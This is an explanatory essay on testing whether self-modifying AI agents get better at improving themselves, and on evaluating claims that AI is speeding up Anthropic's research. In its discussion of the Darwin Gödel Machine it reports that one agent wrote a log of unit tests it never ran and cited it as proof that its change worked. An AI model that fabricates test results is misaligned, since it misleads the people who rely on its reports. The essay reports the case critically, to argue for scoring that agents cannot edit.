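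Better task performance is more plausibly a sign of better self-improvement when the tasks involve programming, because rewriting an agent is also programming. The code repository for *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that modifies its own code, "thereby also improving its ability to modify its own codebase". But fixing a bug that someone has described is easier than working out what is wrong with an agent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier systems favoured agents with high benchmark scores, assuming that these agents would also lead to better modifications later. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search with a measure of whole clades (a clade is an agent together with its descendants).

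### A test for recursion

To test for recursion, researchers can give each generation of the improver the same job. Let $M_0$ be the original improver, $M_1$ the next generation, and so on. Each one gets the same starting agent $A$, language model, tasks and budget, and produces the best agent it can. The researchers repeat this $n$ times per generation and calculate the mean gain on held-out tasks,

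$$G_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(S(A_{t,i})-S(A)\bigr),$$

where $A_{t,i}$ is the agent that $M_t$ produced in its $i$-th run and $S$ is the held-out score. Recursion requires later generations to produce larger gains, so $G_1$ should exceed $G_0$, $G_2$ should exceed $G_1$, and so on, by more than the noise. If $G_t$ stays flat, each new agent may still outscore the last because it inherits earlier gains, but the system is not getting better at improving.

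The improvers have to start from the same agent because easy gains run out. An improver that starts from a highly tuned agent may achieve less than a worse improver that starts from a crude one. For the comparison to use equal compute, the budget has to include the improver's own tokens. Each improver also has to stay unchanged during its run, or the result will reflect several generations of improver.

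An early system, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) by Zelikman and colleagues, judged improvers in roughly this way. Its improver is a short program that calls a language model to improve other programs. In each round, STOP runs the current improver on its own code to look for a better one, without changing the language model. STOP scores an improver by the quality of the solutions it produces on other tasks, on the theory that a program that is good at improving solutions may also be good at improving itself. The average score rose over the few rounds tested with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5.

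### The frozen-improver control

A check that needs fewer resources is to compare a self-modifying run with a frozen-improver control, in which the original improver makes every change. The control can still make progress because the edited agents accumulate changes and the search keeps the good ones.

In this invented example, the same self-modifying run is compared with two possible controls:

| Round | Self-modifying run | Control, case A | Control, case B |
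|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 35% | 35% | 27% |
| 40 | 44% | 43% | 31% |
| 60 | 49% | 49% | 33% |

Search alone explains the whole rise in case A, while 16 of the 29 points gained in case B depend on changes to the improver. Someone who saw only the self-modifying run could not tell which case it was. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, such systems improve themselves more when they get more compute, but that would also be true in case A.

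The control can't show whether the improver kept getting better. One useful change in the third round could produce the same gap as steady improvement over all sixty.

### What happened when researchers froze the improver

The systems with such controls all rewrite their own harness, one of the five kinds of self-improvement claim. In *Darwin Godel Machine*, the agent can't edit the archive of earlier agents or the rule for choosing which one to modify next. One stripped-down version of the system, with a frozen improver, gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full system's 30, and finished ten points behind it on Polyglot. The other, which had no archive, made no progress on Polyglot. These results suggest that the evolved agents were better at making changes, although the SWE-bench comparison is based on single runs.

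The developers also found false test reports. In one case, an agent wrote a log of unit tests that it had never run, then relied on the log as evidence that its change worked. Scores in a test for recursion should therefore come from a program that the agent can't edit.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what its agent should change. Hyperagents makes this procedure editable too. Each hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent, the improver, that can rewrite both parts. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system and a frozen-improver control for 100 rounds each, five times. One task was the prediction of paper acceptances, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks, with 95% confidence intervals:

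| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Frozen improver | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

The full system clearly did better on both tasks. On the robot task, the frozen improver achieved about half of the full system's gain. On the paper task, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and in most runs the frozen improver did not fix this. The original improver was deliberately simple, so there was a lot of room to improve it.

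Compute may also explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of rounds, but an evolved agent could make more model calls per round than the original. They estimate that a full run used about 84 million tokens, 33 million of them for writing modifications. A comparison with equal token budgets would show whether the evolved improvers were better or just used more compute.

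Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, tested a different kind of loop, in which the agent sees no benchmark scores during the search. Instead, it reads records of earlier editing sessions, including failed commands and awkward file searches, and changes its code to avoid such problems. Each search has two lines of agents and lasts ten generations. In the control, the original agent read the records and made every edit. The table shows the percentage of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over the two final agents:

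| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Frozen improver | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| Full system | 76.2 | 86.7 |

The full system succeeded more often with both model families, but only by four and seven successes in 240 attempts. With one search per version, chance could easily explain these differences. Yang and colleagues call for more work on how consistently the gains appear across independent searches.

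SelfSearch also shows how a system could get better at improving itself without its task score reflecting it. The GPT agents built a tool for reading records of earlier sessions and used it to find and copy each other's inventions. They never used it on the 269 benchmark tasks, so any benefit would show up only in the quality of later edits.

Comparisons with other systems can't replace the control. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that revises its own search methods while working on a problem. On ten optimization contests, its average score was 20.5% higher than EvoX's. This is good evidence that Organon is a strong search system, but measuring what the revisions contributed would require running the same agent with them switched off.

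### Progress with an improver that never changed

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by Srikanth and colleagues, describes AIDE², a system that improved substantially in what was effectively a frozen-improver run. An outer agent rewrote the code of an inner agent, which then worked on machine-learning and programming tasks on a fixed dollar budget. The system kept a rewrite only if it raised the inner agent's average score on hidden data. The outer agent stayed the same throughout. It was a production research agent that people had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

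In eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals. Seven were accepted, and the inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-designed agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so about 60% of the gain came from closing the gap with it. Two further runs ended with two and four accepted rewrites.

The gains carried over to four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Agent | Optimization contests | Machine-learning competitions | Weather forecasting | Research code |
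|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| After step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| After step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-designed agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The final agent was clearly better than the human-designed one on the contests and about equal on research code. This result is useful, but the improved agents did not make any of the improvements themselves.

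*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose prompts, tools, notes and improvement procedure are all editable, but no edit to the improvement procedure succeeded. A fixed program accepts an edit only if the edit neither noticeably lowers scores nor raises costs by more than half. In six days, with about $180 of model usage, the system produced four results in quantum information that beat the published records.

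Only one change that the system wrote for itself reached the acceptance test. It added four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. The version with this advice scored 0.944 on the development tasks, against 0.927 without it, and both versions scored 1.000 on held-out tasks. The system rejected the change because the new version cost twice as much to run. Ganesan states that the unmodified version made every discovery, and that there is not yet evidence of the system improving itself on these problems. A person made some of the most important changes. After Ganesan rewrote the list of search strategies for mathematics, the next session produced one of the four new results.

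### Putting the improved agent in charge

AIDE² tested whether an improved agent was also a better improver. It started six new runs from the agent that the main run had reached at step 47. Three runs used that same agent as the outer agent, and the other three used the human-designed agent. After 50 steps, the runs averaged 0.780 with the improved outer agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one.

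On average, the improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-designed agent. This would be a useful saving if more runs confirmed it, but the team considers three runs of each agent too few to draw that conclusion and describes the cost of a definitive test as prohibitive. Both agents' average scores also ended within 0.004 of the main run's final score, so there may have been little left to gain on these tasks. So far, the improved agent has been better than the human-designed agent at research tasks, but not measurably better at improving agents.

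Hyperagents provides the best positive result. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave them a new job, building an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver stayed frozen for 50 rounds. The researchers also transferred the two parts of the hyperagent separately:

| Evolved part carried over | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
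|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Every run that paired an evolved improver with the original task agent beat every run in which neither part had evolved, a result with a 1 in 252 probability by chance. The evolved improvers had acquired general tools, such as a record of each version's score and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. The same test on improvers from a hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gave a median gain of zero, so anything that system had learned about improving did not transfer to this task.

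The size of the gain calls for some caution because the starting grader scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format. Once an agent formats its answers correctly and is reasonably accurate, its score can jump by 0.5 or more, as happened in one run with the original improver. The test may mostly measure whether an improver gets an agent to produce usable answers. Starting both improvers from a working grader would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues did start an evolved improver from a published grader that scored 0.670, and the score rose to 0.700 after 200 rounds.

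The advantage also shrank with time. When the whole system could keep modifying itself for 200 rounds, runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs from the original reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved hyperagents improved faster, but there is no good evidence that they could reach a higher final score.

### When the model's weights stay fixed

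None of these systems changed the weights of its language model. A better harness can give the model useful tools, keep its prompts short and choose well among its attempts, but the model still has to write the edits.

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks at least some of the time and never solves the other 30. A harness that splits hard tasks into easier steps might solve some of those 30. But a harness that only chooses among the model's attempts can't score above 70, so gains from better selection will run out as the score nears that limit. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, although they suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible.

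A harness can matter as much as a stronger model. On the optimization contests, with a budget of $20 per run, the final AIDE² agent scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1796 with the stronger Claude Fable 5. Part of this advantage came from fixing the starting agent's wasteful design, which put its entire history into every prompt. 48 of its runs ended early because the prompt outgrew the model's context window.

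The gains transferred unevenly to other models. On the machine-learning competitions, the final AIDE² agent's advantage with Fable 5 was within one standard error. SelfSearch's harnesses found with GPT-5.6 Sol raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 81.7% to 83.3% and 85.0%, while those found with DeepSeek's larger model raised it to 86.7%. A harness that compensates for one model's weaknesses may add little to a model without those weaknesses.

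Evidence of recursion would require the new model to produce larger improvements with the evolved harness than with the original one, not just higher task scores. If the harness also helped to train the next model, the feedback would reach the weights, but that loop would involve a whole company.

### How many generations it takes

Two generations can show that the improver got better once. At least three are necessary to see whether the next step was larger or smaller than the first, and noise usually makes three too few. The table gives invented values of $G_t$, in percentage points, for three systems that look identical at first:

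| Generation | Levelling off | Steady growth | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 |

If the gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.9. At generation 2, the three systems would be indistinguishable. Compounding could be distinguished from levelling off by generation 4, but not clearly from steady growth until about generation 6. Reaching generation 6 means testing seven improvers with five runs each, or 35 searches. Slower compounding would take longer to detect.

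None of the published results described here meets that standard. STOP scored a series of improvers, but over only a few rounds. Hyperagents and AIDE² each compared an evolved improver with one reference improver. SelfSearch ran for ten generations but did not measure how well each generation improved a common starting agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds but compared only the full system with a frozen one. There is good evidence from Hyperagents, and suggestive evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine, that the improver got better by one step, but there is no evidence yet that such gains compound.

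This experiment can be affordable for a small system. A SelfSearch run with DeepSeek models cost $4.03, and testing a final agent on 120 tasks cost about $2. At those prices, 35 searches with two final agents each would cost roughly $300. SelfSearch's gains were only a few points, so the experiment would probably need more tasks or more runs, but even with ten times as much testing of the final agents, the total would be less than $2,000.

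## Judging claims that AI is speeding up a laboratory's research

A test that costs less than $2,000 for a small agent is impractical for a whole company. Anthropic can't train seven generations of Claude five times each, and it can't repeat the past year without Claude to see how much slower its research would have gone. It has records of its own work instead, but few include a control group. The same checks still help, because each figure depends on what was measured, what it was compared with, and what else changed over the same period.

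### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its main evidence in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*:

| Figure | What it measures | What the comparison lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Share of lines added to the company's codebase, May 2026 | Any measure of the time saved |
| Eight times as much code per engineer | Lines merged per person per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Engineers doing the same work without AI |
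| Four times as much output | Median estimate by 130 research staff, March 2026 | Any measured output |
| Better next step in 64% of cases | Claude's suggestions against researchers' choices at 129 moments | Moments picked at random |

The 80% figure doesn't measure how much time Claude saved. An engineer who spends as long describing and checking a change as they once spent typing it would save no time, even if Claude wrote every line. The count is conservative, because the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated files.

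The eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer is good evidence that Claude changed how much code people produce. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 when it could work alone for longer. The rise is weaker evidence about productivity, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to do that work, so the fixes probably didn't save four years of labor.

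The survey asked staff to compare their output with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. That wording sensibly excludes work they took on only because they had AI, but the answers are still guesses, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower than staff reported.

For the comparison of next steps, Anthropic found moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

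In all 129 moments, the researcher's choice had room for improvement. In a second set of 127, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, the overall rate would be about 42%, but nobody has counted how common they are. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison with people. The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful, because both models were tested on the same moments and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. A stronger test would pick moments at random, then carry out both suggestions and see which worked better.

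### Why self-reports are weak evidence

In 2025 the evaluation group METR ran a trial with 16 open-source developers and 246 tasks, and randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each task. According to Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

Today's models are far better than those of early 2025, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate their effect. The trial still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 divided by 0.8). Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's median from 4 to 2.7, though there is no particular reason to expect the same error. Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

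In a later survey, engineers and researchers estimated that AI sped up their own work by a factor of around 2 on average. Kwa reports that METR could not run a randomized trial to measure the effect because AI now helped developers so much that they preferred to use it.

Such preferences can bias a trial as well as stop it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving is 25%. If developers keep four-fifths of the tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, because they don't want to risk doing them without AI, the trial will measure a saving of only about 8%. It would understate the benefit, while the developers' estimates might still overstate it.

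How a company words a survey also matters. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would therefore have given the same answer.

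Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, which METR called a miscount in its review of the original report. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could also bias the results downward. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on outside evidence, such as months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

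### From more code to more research

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by working out how much faster research must be if code output has risen eightfold. The calculation uses a standard economic formula in which research output is

$$Y=c^{\beta}\,o^{1-\beta},$$

where $c$ is the amount of code, $o$ is the amount of everything else that researchers do, and $\beta$ is the share of their time that they spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor $M$ and nothing else changes, research output rises by $M^\beta$. With $M=8$ and $\beta=0.5$, that is 2.83.

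The formula assumes that code can partly substitute for other work. Kwa varied how easily it can, and the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of values. If extra code is of little use, researchers will shift their time to other work, so an eightfold rise in code means each hour of coding has become far more productive, which frees a lot of time. If extra code is very useful, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup per hour can explain the rise. When Kwa assumed that AI mostly speeds up less important code, the answer fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

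The conclusion depends more on $\beta$, which Kwa set at one half after asking people what seemed reasonable. The basic formula gives a speedup above 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding, since $8^{1/3}=2$. If they spent 30%, the speedup is 1.87.

The speedup estimate also depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task, even though AI slowed them down on average. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83, the middle estimate, leaves 4.4 times as much code and a research speedup of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and half of it of very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, and Kwa's formula would give a speedup of only 1.6.

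Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and reached 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa fairly replies that longer code can't easily explain that later rise unless the newer models are much wordier than the older ones. The reply is less convincing about the code's value, because people who can produce code with almost no effort may produce a lot that they don't need.

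Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, defines the speedup from AI as how much faster every employee would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be equally happy without AI. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the speedup from Mythos Preview is about 1.55, and suggests that well-informed Anthropic staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

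Part of the disagreement with the survey may come from the definition of "four times as productive." It could mean having four times as many employees, making each one four times as fast, or doing tasks this week that would take four times as long by hand. Having four times as many employees would help much less than making each one four times as fast, because a larger team needs more coordination. The post criticizes Anthropic for having published almost nothing about what the survey asked. But 1.55 is itself an informed guess, not a measurement, so it can't show that Kwa's estimate is too high.

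### Faster coding, faster research and faster progress

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. This is Amdahl's law, from computing. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times as fast. Take a ten-week project with five weeks of coding and five of planning, reading and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, those five weeks shrink to about four and a half days (at seven days a week), the project takes 5.6 weeks, and research goes 1.78 times as fast. Even with instant coding it could only double in speed. If one of the other five weeks was for reviewing code, and the review now takes two weeks because there is more to check, the speedup falls to 1.5. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

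This strict version of the law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code. If half of the work was coding, total code output could then at most double, but it rose eightfold, so the code per project must have at least quadrupled. Kwa and Rush are really disagreeing about how much that additional code contributes.

Faster researchers also don't speed up progress by the same factor, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood Research's post offers a rough formula. If researchers become $L$ times as fast and the compute for experiments stays the same, work on better algorithms goes $L^{0.55}$ times as fast. Algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the other third, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of

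$$\tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Applying this to the estimates so far gives:

| Estimate | Researchers | Work on algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| The ten-week project | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic's survey, taken literally | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Needed to double overall progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

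An eightfold speedup in coding has become a 25% speedup in progress by the second row. The exponent is uncertain, and Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, researchers who work four times as fast would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. By contrast, Anthropic estimated in April that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or a factor of about 40 if the survey's 4 is the starting point.

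### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a much more thorough outside study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen staff, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

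METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence is mainly an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, and covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. In the simplest form of that theory, a model with ability $a$ passes a test of difficulty $d$ with probability

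$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

Fitting the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together puts all the models on one scale, even if they took different tests. To look for acceleration, researchers fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one. If scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
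|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast. Or other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks, in which case including those models may make the estimate too low.

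Even within Anthropic, the estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models also make it less likely that there was only a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, as one could argue from the public models alone.

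A real acceleration on an index may have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier speedup around when developers introduced reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning. The speedup appeared on three of four measures but not on the fourth, which gave models little room for trial and error.

More computing power is the obvious alternative explanation. Companies were already using more each year before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if its use began growing faster. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

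METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Using the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, AI would account for only 0.32 of the 0.4 increase.

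Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than 50% of that acceleration. R&D compute includes both the compute used to train models and the compute used for experiments that test new ideas. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Suppose researchers' speed and experiment compute both rise fourfold. By Redwood's formula, faster researchers alone would speed up work on algorithms by 2.1 times, more compute alone by 1.9 times, and both together by 4 times. If Anthropic would have bought the compute anyway, it would be a mistake to credit AI with the whole fourfold gain. If it bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, part of that gain is an indirect effect of AI. Measuring this effect would require figures for experiment compute and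 an account of why the company bought it.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion therefore deserves weight as the judgement of informed outsiders who were free to disagree with the company, but others can't reproduce it.

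Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, researchers must have become perhaps ten times as fast. The speedup has to be larger than the doubling because compute limits their experiments and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence for that, and the staff's figure is a self-report.

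A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on the same number. It applies when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report described the speedup from AI as large but still less than twofold. An unpublished version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

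METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A company hides this uncertainty if it reports only which side of the threshold it is on, rather than a range.

### Better ways to measure the acceleration

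A company could run several tests that separate AI's effect from everything else that changed:

| Design | Main cost | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw AI from randomly chosen projects | Slower work on those projects | How much faster AI makes researchers |
| Give randomly chosen teams last year's model | A smaller loss of speed | Whether newer models help research more |
| Match similar projects before assigning them | Planning time | The same questions with fewer projects |
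| Vary the experiment compute independently | Extra accelerator time | How much of the gain comes from compute |
| Register forecasts in advance | A few days of staff time | Whether progress really beat the old trend |

A company could measure how much AI speeds up its research by withdrawing AI from randomly selected projects. Suppose it chooses 100 short projects, fixes their goals, and only then randomly picks 50 to do without AI. Choosing the projects first prevents researchers from holding back the ones they most want AI's help with. If completion times typically vary by a factor of about 2.2 (a standard deviation of 0.8 in their natural logarithm), the 95% interval for the speedup extends by a factor of 1.37 in each direction. A measured speedup of 2.5 would then have an interval of 1.8 to 3.4, ruling out both Redwood's 1.55 and the survey's 4.

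If a project takes one person-week with AI and 2.5 without, the 50 projects without AI would take 75 extra person-weeks, or about a year and a half of one researcher's time. A large company can spare that time, though its competitors would continue their own research meanwhile. The main weakness is that staff may be out of practice at working without AI. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months, so results from the first weeks without AI would exaggerate its value. Short projects also can't show whether AI helps people choose a good direction for the next year.

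Giving half of the teams last year's model avoids some of these problems, and fewer people would probably refuse. This design resembles a frozen-improver control, but it measures only what the newer model adds, not the total effect of AI.

The company can pair projects of similar size and difficulty, then toss a coin to decide which project in each pair uses AI. If matching removes half of the variance in the comparison, half as many projects will give an equally precise answer. Comparing new AI-assisted projects with similar old ones takes even less effort, but the evidence is much weaker without the coin toss, because teams tend to use AI where it works best and tools also improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

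**Fixed compute.** Both groups should have the same compute for experiments, and the company should record the compute used to run the AI separately. To test Tadepalli's argument, it would need four groups, with and without AI at both normal and doubled experiment compute. By Redwood's formula, doubling the compute alone should speed up work on algorithms by a factor of only 1.37. That is about as large as the margin of error in the 100-project trial, so measuring it well would take several hundred projects. This is probably the most expensive of the designs, but it could measure the exponent that Redwood's formula assumes.

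Before training a model, the company could register two forecasts with an outside group, one based on the old trend and one that assumes AI is speeding up research. If the index stands at 150 and used to rise 10 points a year, the old trend predicts 155 after six months, and a rate 1.9 times as high predicts 159.5. Anthropic already makes forecasts of this kind, since the data METR lists as having received includes forecasts of a future model's metrics. Fixing the index, starting date and method in advance would stop anyone from choosing among analyses whose results range from 1.1 to 2.9. If the forecast of faster progress proved correct, it would confirm that the pace had changed but would not show why.

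Companies could also collect routine data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and recommend using them in combination, since each has weaknesses that others can offset. Several bear directly on the disputes about Anthropic:

- Time-tracking software would show how researchers divide their days. Kwa's model implies that they now spend 17%, 50% or 83% of their time coding, depending on how well code substitutes for other work, so the real figure would test it. The company would have to build the software and protect people's privacy.
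- The share of AI-written code and analyses that turn out to have defects would help show how much of the eightfold rise is useful. This requires tagging each output and tracking it for months.
- Figures for headcount, the division of compute between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on compute are relatively easy to compile. They would show whether the company was also adding people or machines, but not what effect AI had.
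- The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score would separate better methods from larger training runs. Calculating it may require training extra models.

Better surveys would cost the least. METR recommends surveying more people, wording questions neutrally and letting respondents answer with any percentage. Redwood Research would prefer that an outside organization survey people who understand exactly which kind of speedup they are estimating. A careful survey can't replace a trial. But asking respondents before a trial how large they expect the effect to be, then comparing their predictions with the result, would show how far to trust their answers when no trial is possible.

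Some of these figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing them only with auditors or key government officials, or publishing totals for the whole industry. An industry total would protect individual companies, but it would also hide an acceleration at any one of them.
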